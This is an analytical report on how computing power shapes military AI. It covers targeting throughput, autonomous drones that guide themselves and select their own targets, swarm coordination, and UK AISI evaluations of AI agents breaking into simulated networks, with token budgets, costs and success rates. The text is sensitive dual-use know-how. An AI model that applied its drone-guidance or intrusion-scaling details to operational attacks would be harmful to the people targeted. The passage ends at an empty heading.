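By a rough calculation, the sixteen H100s that the PLA laboratory requested could prepare files on about 10,000 candidate targets a day. This assumes that the chips run at 10% of their peak and that a language model with 70 billion parameters reads and writes 100,000 tokens about each candidate. If the documents are short enough for the usual rule of two operations per parameter per token to apply, each candidate takes 1.4 × 10¹⁶ operations.

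That is 29 times the average number of targets that US forces struck each day in Iran. A model ten times larger that used ten times as many tokens would need 1,600 chips for the same work. Those chips would cost at most $96 million at the prices Allen gave for 2025. An army under tight export controls might struggle to get that many, but a major power probably could if it prioritized targeting.

With so many proposals, the number of strikes would depend on reviewers and weapons, not chips. Reviewing 10,000 candidates in eight hours would take more than 300 officers at 15 minutes per candidate, but only seven at the 20 seconds that Abraham's sources described. A headquarters can therefore raise its output about 45-fold without more chips by checking each candidate less. If it doubles its proposals instead and 10% are still wrong, reviewers must catch twice as many mistakes. The extra proposals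 may also be less certain than the first ones.

US weapons ran short in the war with Iran. By August the Army had used "virtually all" of two types of long-range precision missile, according to two of the three sources in Arab News' *US has used ‘virtually all’ of its long-range precision missiles* (2026). CBS News' *U.S. has used nearly all its stockpile of long-range missiles* reports much the same. Ynet's *US faces 4-year missile rebuild as Iran nuclear sites remain possible targets* (2026) reports that rebuilding missile stocks would take four years, and lists concerns about Tomahawk cruise missiles and Patriot interceptors. President Trump denied that a shortage had stopped the strikes and said the country had "far more than we need" (The Jerusalem Post's *US officials claim munitions shortage wouldn't hinder renewed Iran strikes*). He may be right about the total, which includes many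 cheaper bombs, but aircraft must fly much closer to the target to drop those, so they are not a full substitute for long-range missiles.

Cooper reported in July that a two-week campaign against Iran's ability to attack ships had also exhausted most of its targets, according to an Axios report summarised in Ynet's *CENTCOM chief urged halt to Hormuz strikes as targets ran out* (2026). Iran was still attacking ships and American forces in November, so the United States had evidently run out of identified targets while Iran still had weapons.

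The search for Iran's remaining launchers is the best case for more compute in targeting. If American archives hold unexamined pictures of them, the military could use extra chips to find them. Extra chips could also help locate a launcher that moves every hour before it moves again. But if Iran keeps its launchers in tunnels, more processing of the same pictures won't help, and the military needs different sensors or spies.

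The Pentagon says it needs more compute. Mazol called it "one of our biggest challenges", in remarks that Harper reported. He mostly meant secure compute, since the military cannot train models on classified data in commercial data centres. He was also promoting AI Arsenal, a programme of government-owned data centres that Congress had yet to fund. Still, the shortage is plausible, because serving a large staff takes many more chips than preparing target files. If each of MSS's 100,000 users had the same 70-billion-parameter model process 200,000 tokens a day, the system would need about 320 H100s running around the clock, and several times as many to cover busy hours. The same use by 3 million people on GenAI.mil would take nearly 10,000 H100s running around the clock.

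Those chips might improve planning, maintenance and supply, and so affect strikes indirectly. Stanley said that the Pentagon was already "really good" at tactical uses and that its weakness was supplying a war that lasts for months. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco similarly argue that artillery units that find targets faster will run out of ammunition sooner unless resupply also speeds up. Software could plan the deliveries in minutes, but factories would still have to make enough shells.

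### Speed, judgement and precision

Critics at a Washington hearing in September warned that AI may propose targets faster than people can authenticate them (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official, argues that reviewers have too little time to check that each target is legitimate, and that a single design flaw can cause many errors because software now combines so much of the intelligence (O'Connor, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026). He adds that leaders have confused the number of strikes with progress towards victory.

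Psychology gives some support to the first argument. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite automation bias, the well-documented tendency to rely too much on a computer's answer. They also worry that commanders who see the software work quickly will cut the staff and time for decisions that still need human judgement. An officer who assumes that the system "already cross-checks everything" may stop double-checking. A human would then still approve every strike, as Cooper promised, but the approval would add little protection.

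The strike on a girls' school in Minab on the first day of the war killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, according to O'Connor. US officials confirmed American involvement, according to press reports, which attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Outdated intelligence caused disasters long before language models existed, and the Pentagon has not released the findings of its inquiry, so it is too early to say how much the software contributed.

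Supporters reply that AI can make targeting more precise. CSIS claims that MSS can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but offers no test of this. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco argue more concretely that a shared, current target list prevents mistakes. When commands keep separate copies, one may remove a building and mark it as protected while another still plans to bomb it. They conclude that the net effect on civilians will depend largely on how well leaders implement the system and oversee its use.

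Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He said that AI that copies existing procedures can repeat those errors faster, and that militaries rarely ask for tools that would prevent them.

Such tools would need few chips. A 70-billion-parameter model could check 100 pictures of each site before a day with 1,000 strikes, looking for a playground, a queue of patients or other signs of civilian use. At 1,000 tokens a picture, sixteen H100s running at 30% of their peak would finish in about 50 minutes. The military would also need recent pictures of every site, and an officer with the time and authority to cancel a strike when the model finds such signs.

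## Drones and other autonomous systems

A headquarters can run its targeting software in a data centre, but a drone often has to operate without one. Both armies in Ukraine jam the radio signals that link drones to their operators. When the link fails, the drone can use only its onboard computer, which may cost less than $250.

More data-centre accelerators can help produce a better model for a drone before it flies and better orders for it during the flight. But the model has to fit on the drone's small chip, and the orders can reach the drone only while its communications link works.

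### Seeing, navigating and steering

The onboard computer repeats the same cycle many times a second:

1. It finds the target in the latest camera picture, using a small neural network or a simpler tracking program.
2. It estimates the drone's position. If jamming blocks satellite navigation, it can compare the ground below with stored pictures of the route.
3. It works out the turn needed to stay on course and adjusts the motors or control surfaces.

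The drone has to carry a small computer for this work, because a distant one would respond too slowly and a large one would draw too much power. Sending a picture to a data centre and getting a reply might take 200 milliseconds. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour travels 5.6 metres in that time, more than the width of a tank. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, roughly as much as the motors of a small attack quadcopter, while a computer module made for drones and robots draws 10 to 40 watts.

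The simplest onboard guidance barely needs AI. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) describes its use on the Molniya, a cheap Russian attack drone made of foam and plywood. The operator picks a target on the video, and the software follows that patch of contrast or movement and corrects the flight path, even if the link to the operator fails. The software cannot tell a tank from a tractor. This is a form of terminal guidance, the engineering term for steering a drone in the last stage of its flight.

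Other systems can recognise objects. ZIR, a Ukrainian module the size of a bar of soap, can identify infantry, trucks, artillery and tanks. Its manufacturer says it can lock on from a kilometre away, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*.

### The chips in the wreckage

In August 2026 Ukrainian military intelligence announced that it had found a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer for robots, in Russia's new S-71 Monochrome cruise missile. The agency said only that the part "may indicate" the use of AI (Defence Intelligence of Ukraine, *War&Sanctions*, 2026). In *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile*, Leong (2026) identifies the part as the Orin NX with 16 gigabytes of memory, which can perform up to 157 trillion operations per second.

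Russia's V2U attack drone also uses a Jetson Orin, inside a Chinese-made Leetop A203 minicomputer, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone*. iHLS's *Ukrainian Intelligence Uncovers Use of Western Tech in Russian Attack UAV* puts the module's price at $249. Nvidia charges the same for a developer kit with the smaller Orin Nano, which it rates at 67 trillion operations per second. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts* reports that the older Lancet-3 also carries a Jetson. Ukraine uses the Vector reconnaissance drone, which has an Orin on board. More than 500 Vectors were in use by early 2025.

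All of these chips fall far below the main US export threshold, a total processing performance of 4,800. Nvidia advertises speeds for networks in which half of the numbers are zeros that the chip can skip. The export rule uses the speed without skipping, so the scores below are based on half the advertised speed.

| Chip | Advertised 8-bit operations per second | Total processing performance | Share of threshold |
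|---|---|---|---|
| Orin Nano | 67 trillion | 268 | 6% |
| Orin NX, 16 GB | 157 trillion | 628 | 13% |
| H100 | about 4,000 trillion | about 16,000 | about 330% |

These small chips are still fast enough to run a detector on video. A detector that needs 200 billion operations per frame uses 6 trillion per second on ordinary video at 30 frames per second. The Orin NX performs about 24 trillion operations per second at 30% of its peak rate for dense calculations.

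Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia Jetson chip found in Russian cruise missile, Ukraine claims*, writes that AI accelerators are under export control, but small hardware that runs models locally is not. This is roughly right for most buyers but not for Russia, because the United States has effectively banned exports of advanced chips there since early 2022, as TechSpot notes. Jetson modules still reach Russia, and they are hard to keep out because even students can buy them in other countries.

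Nobody has published a count of how many Russian weapons carry these chips. For *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles*, Jackson (2026) searched Ukraine's public database of recovered parts in November and found nine Nvidia entries among 6,377, covering reconnaissance drones, attack drones and the cruise missile. The entries show which weapons contained Nvidia parts but don't show how common those parts are.

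Bondar's wider count covers 705 components useful for AI, including memory and sensors. American companies made 57% of the processors, while Chinese companies supplied less than 9% of all the components. iHLS reports that most of the V2U's hardware is Chinese, but that hardware includes its propulsion, power supply and rangefinder.

China's weapons may depend even less on restricted chips. In 2023 the Beijing researcher Zhou Chenming said that the PLA's active weapons ran mostly on old, easily produced 45- and 28-nanometre chips and did not need A100s or H100s (quoted in the South China Morning Post's *New US export limits on AI chips won’t affect PLA immediately*). The Orin is an 8-nanometre chip, so weapons that recognise their own targets may need something better than Zhou described, though they would still need far less than an H100 on board.

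### Hit rates with terminal guidance

The most quoted figure comes from CSIS's March 2025 study of Ukraine, which found that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%, so a unit needed one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

That would be an enormous gain, but the evidence for it is weak. CSIS relied on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, some of whom sell the systems, and did not report the number of launches. According to the study, precision was "not very high" and Ukrainian forces expected hits within a "reasonable radius", so a drone that lands two metres from a truck might count as a success. In the summary, CSIS describes the improvement as "three to four times", although the midpoints of the two ranges differ by a factor of five.

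The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes the TFL-1, a guidance module for first-person-view (FPV) drones, which pilots fly by watching video from the drone's camera. The module steers the drone for the last 400 to 500 metres, according to RBC-Ukraine, which cites Le Monde. All ten trial launches hit their targets. UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* reports that the 412th Nemesis brigade had a success rate of about 50% in its first 20 combat uses.

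Neither sample is large. A module that hits 80% of the time would hit ten times in a row about one time in nine. Ten hits in 20 are compatible with a true rate between about 30% and 70%. The brigade also did not publish a hit rate for the same crews without the module. Crews may have saved the module for the most heavily jammed places, where an ordinary drone would nearly always fail.

Terminal guidance very probably raises the hit rate. If unguided drones hit 10–20% of the time, the brigade's results suggest an improvement of two and a half to five times. But the 70–80% figure looks more like what a good unit achieves in good conditions than an average for the whole front. In a fair test, the same crews would switch the module on and off at random for a few hundred flights, but that would be difficult to arrange during a war.

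The module costs less than $100, so this improvement did not depend on an advanced chip in the drone.

Adoption was slow at first. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, the Ukrainian and Russian armies both had trouble with machine-learning drones in 2024 and early 2025, and instead expanded their use of fibre-optic drones, which trail a long cable that jamming cannot affect. Russia's Lancet-3 reportedly had glitches in its automatic lock-on. Ukrainian specialists who watched a well-known video of a Lancet hitting a naval drone told Bondar's team that a human had probably steered the Lancet until impact.

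Ukrainian companies announced mass production of guided FPV drones in September 2025. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, head of The Fourth Law, which sells such systems, predicted that most frontline drones would have similar ones within six to nine months, according to Ukraine's Arms Monitor. Trench Art describes AI guidance as widespread on small quadcopters from 2025 and on longer-range fixed-wing drones from 2026.

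### Drones without an antenna

With terminal guidance, a human still chooses the target. On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians, apparently without any operator in contact. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the New York Times investigation and the evidence from Ukrainian experts:

- The drones carried cameras but had no antennas for communicating with an operator.
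- The drone that killed the three flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals.
- Each recovered drone that the reporters examined had a Jetson Orin inside.
- The computer was not encrypted, so the experts could read its terrain pictures and its code, which showed what kinds of object it would attack.

The experts believe that a human operator chooses a site, such as a petrol station, and programs the drone to fly there, and that the software then looks for an object it has learned to recognise, such as a propane tank. This split between human and software choices matters for law as well as engineering, because governments at a UN conference agreed in November 2026 to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons (The Science Diplomat, 2026).

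All of this evidence comes from one side in the war, although the reporters themselves photographed the Nvidia modules in two wrecks. The wreck of the drone that did the killing does not appear in the article. Still, the missing antennas are hard to explain any other way.

Dubow (2026) suggests in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* that this may have been Russia's first use of a drone that both chose its target and attacked on its own. Bondar had concluded in April that Russia had probably fielded such a weapon, the V2U. Its wreckage also lacked the parts needed for remote control. Ukraine is testing its own target-selecting systems in Crimea, and no deaths had been reported by late August.

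Such questions may become harder to settle. Small Wars Journal (2026) warns that drones without data links leave no operator logs or video feeds. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia were lucky to find an unencrypted computer, and Ukrainian manufacturers already encrypt theirs.

### Training on recorded footage and shrinking the model

Engineers usually build a drone's vision model from recorded video. They collect footage, label the objects in it, train the model in a data centre, shrink it to fit the drone's small chip and load it onto the drone.

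Footage is often the hardest part to get. StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* (2026) reports that the guidance for Ukraine's P1-Sun Long interceptor, a quadcopter that hunts Russian Shahed-type drones, came from more than 10,000 videos of earlier interceptions. A country that hadn't shot down thousands of drones could not easily get those videos, however many chips it had. (StrategyPage adds that the interceptor now succeeds "nearly every time", but gives no counts.)

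The training itself takes modest computing power. If each of the 10,000 videos lasts 20 seconds at 30 frames per second, the set contains 6 million frames. Training takes about three times as many operations per frame as running the model, or 600 billion for the detector above. If the software goes through the whole set 100 times, the total is 3.6 × 10²⁰ operations. The sixteen H100s that the PLA laboratory requested could do this in about 21 hours, running at 30% of their peak.

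Extra chips can save people much more time in labelling. If a person spends ten seconds on each frame, labelling 6 million frames takes over 2,000 working days. At 1,000 tokens a frame, a vision-language model with 70 billion parameters could label them all in two days on the sixteen chips. Its labels would include mistakes, which the small model would learn.

Engineers can shrink a model in three main ways, often in combination:

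- **Distillation.** They train the small network on a large one's answers, including how confident the large one is, which often teaches it more than bare labels.
- **Quantisation.** They store each parameter in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16, at some cost in accuracy.
- **Pruning.** They remove connections that hardly affect the output, then train the network a little more to repair the damage.

Even shrunk to 4 bits per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 35 gigabytes, more than twice the Orin NX's memory. A 7-billion-parameter model at the same precision needs 3.5 gigabytes and would fit, but the chip reads its memory at about 100 gigabytes per second, which would limit the model to fewer than 30 tokens a second. That is fast enough for a robot to plan its next task but far too slow for it to steer by generating text.

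Ukrainian developers accept these limits and train many small models, each for a particular drone or camera. CSIS reports that the small models were more accurate on drone footage than a single comprehensive model.

### Learning to fly in simulation

Engineers use reinforcement learning to train a model to outmanoeuvre an aircraft that reacts to it. Recorded video can teach a model to recognise a tank, but it cannot teach this skill. A simulator sends the model data about the situation, and the model outputs a command such as a turn. The simulator then calculates what happens next and assigns a reward, for instance for getting behind the opponent. After many attempts, the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make rewarded actions more likely.

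A crash in a simulator damages nothing, so engineers can train the network over millions of attempts. But no simulator models wind, worn motors or a dirty lens exactly. Engineers vary these properties at random during training so that the network learns to cope with differences, and then correct the simulator with data from real flights.

Training and running an autonomous drone can take little computing power. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, trained a racing drone called Swift in 50 minutes on one desktop computer with a gaming graphics card. Running on an older Jetson module, Swift beat three human champions in 15 of 25 races. But it flew only one course, which it knew in advance, and it faced no enemy fire.

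Air combat is harder. In 2020 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held a contest between programs that fought duels in simulated F-16s. Heron Systems' program won, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. It had an unfair advantage because the simulation always gave it its opponent's exact position. The duels were also limited to guns.

Heron's program reportedly trained for about four billion simulated steps, nearly 13 years of flying at ten steps a second. Heron's chip use isn't public, but if the network had 10 million parameters and trained on each step ten times, training took roughly 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations. One H100 running at 10% of its peak speed could do that in under seven hours. The flight simulator, which normally runs on ordinary processors, may have been a bigger job. At 1,000 steps a second per processor core, four billion steps would take 100 cores about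 11 hours.

DARPA and the US Air Force then moved to a real aircraft, the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that software can fly it. With safety pilots on board, it made 21 test flights under AI control between December 2022 and September 2023, including dogfights against a crewed F-16. The teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during that period. DARPA's announcement did not include how much computing power they used or who won the dogfights. More chips could have helped the teams produce new versions faster, but each version still needed safety checks, an aircraft and a safety pilot, and the programme flew only about twice a month.

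General-purpose robots take far more compute to train. Nvidia's *GR00T N1* (2025), a model with about 2 billion parameters for humanoid robots, took roughly 50,000 H100 chip-hours, or 130 days on sixteen H100s. At the $1.50 per chip-hour that Northwestern Polytechnical University apparently paid to rent H200s, the bill would be about $75,000. A military that wanted one robot model to drive, carry, repair and search buildings would probably need much more compute, and would run short of recordings of robots doing those tasks.

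### Swarms

Drones in a swarm divide up the work and adjust to one another without an operator steering each one. The Institute for the Study of War explains that the drones have to exchange information, share out targets and avoid collisions.

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) wants to operate drone swarms. Probasco and colleagues found a PLA request for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles (320 kilometres). Another request was for a control system that supports deep reinforcement learning, with feedback from humans or software agents. McFaul and Bresnick describe a request for a DeepSeek-based command system for an "unmanned cluster", a group of uncrewed vehicles. There may be many more requests, because Probasco and colleagues left most of those for robots and autonomous vehicles to a later study. None of these requests shows that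 the PLA has a working swarm.

Commanding 80 aircraft takes little computing. A standard algorithm can match 80 aircraft to 80 targets in a way that minimises the total flying distance in roughly half a million steps, which a laptop does in a fraction of a second. Using a language model takes more computing. A 70-billion-parameter model processing a 100-token status report from every aircraft once a second would occupy about four H100s running at 30% of their peak speed. Most commanders would be satisfied with an update every ten seconds, which would need only one chip.

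The radio link is the harder problem, because a ground antenna has a line of sight to an aircraft 320 kilometres away only if the aircraft flies above about 6,000 metres. Drones flying lower need a relay aircraft or a satellite, which the enemy can jam or shoot down.

How much a central computer can do during jamming depends on how much data still gets through. If each of the 80 aircraft sends a 100-byte position report every second, the group needs 64 kilobits per second. If each sends video at 2 megabits per second, the group needs 160 megabits per second, or 2,500 times as much. Partial jamming might therefore leave the central computer able to assign targets but unable to receive video of them. Under complete jamming, the chips in the data centre are of no use to the swarm until the link returns.

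Drones can also coordinate without a distant computer. V2U drones apparently use visual markings to recognise each other and act as a group, according to Bondar. Others use short-range radio. TechSpot reports that the wreck of an MS001, a newer Russian Shahed variant, contained a modem that Ukrainian analysts connect with swarm communication.

But a modem or a painted wing is weak evidence that drones can divide tasks among themselves as a swarm. The Russian company Kronshtadt has promoted a system since 2021 in which one large drone directs up to ten small ones. Bondar found no evidence that it works, and Ukrainian soldiers had not seen it in use. CSIS found only small-scale swarm experiments in Ukraine as of early 2025.

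Large-scale training might improve drone swarm tactics. When many drones learn together, the best move for each depends on what the others do, so the software needs far more practice than it would for a single drone. For comparison, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner et al., 2019) reports that OpenAI's program for Dota 2, a computer game between teams of five, took about 6.7 × 10²² operations to train. Sixteen H100s running at 30% of their peak speed would take 160 days to do that. With 1,000 H100s, engineers could repeat the training every three days and try new tactics or enemy defences each time. The drones could then carry the finished network and would not need the data centre in flight. How well the tactics worked against a real enemy would depend on how accurately the simulator represented jamming, weather and air defences.

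### Chips, data, batteries and production

Russia's experience is the best evidence that an army can field autonomous drones without much data-centre compute. According to Bondar, Russia's national AI strategy puts the country's computing capacity at 0.073 exaflop, with a target of 1 exaflop by 2030. An exaflop is a million trillion operations per second, but the number of chips needed to reach it depends on the precision of those operations. Russia's 0.073 exaflop equals the peak speed of about 73 H100s at 16 bits, or about 1,100 at the 64 bits usual in supercomputer rankings. Even the higher number is less than 1% of the largest cluster that Allen described in 2025.

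The official figure is probably out of date and may leave out military machines. Russia also adapts open-weight models trained on other countries' chips, such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. So although the case shows that a country can get this far with little large-scale compute of its own, it doesn't prove that such compute is irrelevant to drones.

Production often matters more than better software. Bondar cites reports of about 2,200 launches of the Molniya-2 in September 2025, compared with roughly 400 of the Lancet. A Lancet costs about $50,000, while the basic Molniya reportedly started at around $300. Suppose half of the 2,200 Molniya-2s hit something. A better AI model that raised the rate to 60% would add 220 hits a month, and so would building 20% more drones with the old AI model. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Ukraine's president wants to raise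 the number of long-range drones launched at Russia from over 300 a day to 1,000. It would be very hard to match that increase by improving software alone.

The price of the onboard computer also matters, because a $249 module would nearly double the cost of a $300 Molniya. Fitting one to all 2,200 Molniyas would cost about $550,000 a month, as much as 9 to 22 leading data-centre chips cost in 2025. An army that already has a decent AI model would probably do better to buy the modules than the chips.

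Batteries and engines limit drones in ways that an AI model cannot change. The first Molniya could fly 30 to 40 kilometres, and a second engine raised that to as much as 80. Better route planning might save some energy, but it would not double the range.

Collecting new data can delay improvements even when chips are available. Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that recognises drones and missiles by their sound, needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new weapon before its engineers can retrain the model. If the training then takes a day, ten times as many chips would shorten the process from eight days to a little over seven.

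Federico Mantellassi of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy told the South China Morning Post in 2023 that more advanced chips would mean "more accurate and capable autonomous weapons". In Ukraine, gains in accuracy have so far come mostly from cheap modules and battlefield footage. The prediction may hold better for air combat, swarms and general-purpose robots, where training takes more computing power and simulators can supply some of the experience the systems lack.

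An army could also need many chips if it kept enough simple models up to date. For example, it might retrain 1,000 detectors every week to cover different drones, cameras, seasons and enemy disguises. If each took 16 H100s 21 hours to train, the army would need about 2,000 H100s. Engineers could cut that number sharply by adjusting the old models instead of training new ones from scratch.

The Ukrainian defence ministry's video platform automatically analyses only the most difficult recorded footage, because the analysis uses so much computing power. More data-centre chips would let it process the rest, and some of the vehicles it found there could become training examples for the next drone model.

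## Cyber operations

Intelligence services break into other people's computers to copy secrets, armed forces may do it to disable a power grid or an air-defence network, and defenders try to keep both out. Nearly all of this work happens on computers, so extra computing power can improve the result more directly than it does in targeting or drone warfare. More chips cannot put another satellite over a submarine or restore a drone's jammed radio link, but cyber operations depend less on such equipment. The public evidence on cyber operations is also better, because a British government body has measured how an AI system's results change when it gets more compute for the same break-in.

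### What an agent does with its tokens

An agent for cyber work is a language model combined with software that lets it run commands on a computer. The model reads its goal and a record of what has happened so far, then proposes an action. The software carries out the action, adds the result to the record and calls the model again, repeating this cycle hundreds of times if necessary.

A spy agency's AI agent looks for a way into a network, works towards the machines that hold the kind of files the agency wants, and picks out which files to copy. An agent used in an attack tries to damage the machines or switch them off. A defender's agent searches its organisation's code for flaws, drafts repairs, and reads security alarms to decide which ones a person should check.

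Token use grows quickly because the model needs the record of its earlier actions at every step. If each action adds 2,000 tokens to the record and the model rereads all of it each time, 300 actions use about 90 million tokens. Chips can store much of the work from earlier readings, so the average token takes less computation than it would in a new document.

Extra compute can be used to train a better model, run an agent longer on one network, or run many agents at once. More time helps an agent recover from dead ends. Repeated attempts also help more in cyber operations than in intelligence analysis, because an agent can usually tell at once whether an action worked.

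### Seven models on two simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, measures these abilities on cyber ranges, simulated networks built for practising attacks and defence. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two ranges. "The Last Ones" is a corporate network of about 20 machines, and taking it over requires 32 steps. "Cooling Tower" simulates an industrial control system and has seven steps.

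Each tenfold increase in tokens raised performance by about the same number of steps. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and the researchers saw no plateau. The operator needed a larger budget to get this gain, but no particular technical skill.

The 59% is a relative improvement, probably for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which averaged 9.8 steps of The Last Ones with 10 million tokens. A 59% increase would bring that to 15.6, close to the average of 16 at 100 million tokens in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The improvement is large, but the last six steps took another 90 million tokens, nine times as many as the first ten.

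Newer models also did much better with the same number of tokens. With 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in August 2024, averaged 1.7 steps on The Last Ones, while Opus 4.6, released eighteen months later, averaged 9.8.

The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack. By that estimate, the remaining ten steps take longer on average, so counting steps somewhat overstates the models' progress. AISI has since raised its estimate for the whole attack to 20 hours. On Cooling Tower, the most recent models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, and none got beyond the third.

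### What an attempt costs

AISI also worked with the security company Irregular on shorter tasks that each test a particular skill. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes how the two organisations gave models released before and during November 2025 much higher limits than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns.

Each doubling of the token budget raised the models' success rate on AISI's tasks by roughly the same number of percentage points. Newer models gained more from large budgets than older models, which tended to lose track of what they had done. The models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI cautions that its samples are big enough to show the trend but too small to give exact success rates. The pattern may be specific to cyber work. Results from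 METR, a research group that measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, suggest that it doesn't hold for all software engineering.

An average run with the 50-million-token limit cost AISI around $10, and the most expensive run cost less than $60. Irregular spent between $1 and $20 on most of its challenges and nearly $100 on a few hard ones.

Irregular proposed measuring the economics by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. AISI and Irregular found that it first falls and then rises as the budget grows. These invented numbers show why:

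| Tokens per attempt | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | $0.40 | 1% | $40 |
| 10 million | $2 | 20% | $10 |
| 50 million | $10 | 30% | $33 |

Almost every attempted attack by an AI agent on a tiny budget ends before it makes progress, while much of a very large budget goes to agents that made a fatal mistake early and will never recover. A criminal who can rob any of a thousand companies would stop at 10 million tokens and move on to the next victim. An intelligence service that wants the files of one particular ministry would pay for 50 million, because $33 is nothing compared with their value. Extra compute is therefore worth buying up to a larger budget in espionage than in crime.

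### From three runs in ten to every run

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, one of two cyber ranges. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version completed both ranges the following month. AISI then built harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, gives results from the hardest one.

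| Published | Range | Model | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs |
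| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts are too few to conclude that the newer version of Mythos Preview was twice as good as the older version at The Last Ones. Even twelve successes in twelve attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 78%. But the overall improvement is far too large to be due to chance.

Zero Energy is a cyber range that simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security than AISI's older ranges and, unlike them, no weak route planted for models to find. The two Astra models tested hypotheses and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. GPT-6.2 Astra's median solution took 15.4 hours and cost $168 (Constantin 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. The five hours in the headline was the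 fastest run, which cost about $50.

These results support OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its safety rules. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when given only a broad goal. Zero Energy is evidence of the second ability.

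AISI also tracks the length of the tasks that models complete, measured by how long a human expert would take. In February 2026, it estimated that the task length at which the best models succeed 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task for these estimates, partly because without the limit, the newest models succeed too often for it to calculate a length.

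### Buying tokens or waiting for a better model

Opus 4.6 completed about six more steps on The Last Ones when it used ten times as many tokens. A run of 100 million tokens with that model costs roughly $85, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, so the six extra steps cost about $75 per attempt.

Over the eighteen months of AISI's first study, new models added 8.1 steps at a fixed 10 million tokens, or 0.45 a month. At that rate, a tenfold increase in tokens added about as many steps as 13 months of new models. By the spring of 2026, new models were adding steps much faster. Mythos Preview came out two months after Opus 4.6 and averaged 22 steps at 100 million tokens, six more than Opus 4.6 with the same budget. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken about 13 months.

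Rather than waiting, an agency could have tried to get Opus 4.6 through all 32 steps just by using more tokens. If the trend continued far beyond the budgets AISI tested, the average run would need roughly 400 to 600 times as many tokens and cost $30,000 to $50,000, which a government could afford. But the trend may well break down, because a model that cannot solve a particular step will fail at it however long it runs. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of the same range and then stalled.

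The contrast is starker on the Zero Energy range, where GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, failed every attempt and GPT-6 Astra, released later that year, solved it every time it finished. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes AISI's caveat that the older model might have succeeded with more time or tokens. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a smaller gap between the same two models. The average success rate rose from 27% to 59% on multi-step scenarios and from 17% to 39% on hard challenges involving real software and hardware. Neither model solved any of the challenges that Irregular classes as elite.

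At present, using a better model usually works better than generating more tokens with an existing one, and it often costs less per solution. Producing a better model takes far more chips, but those chips belong to the developer. An armed force that gets a thousand more accelerators can use them to generate more tokens, which is the weaker option. Its access to better models depends on how fast the country's AI companies can train them and on whether it is allowed to use foreign ones.

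### What the simulated networks leave out

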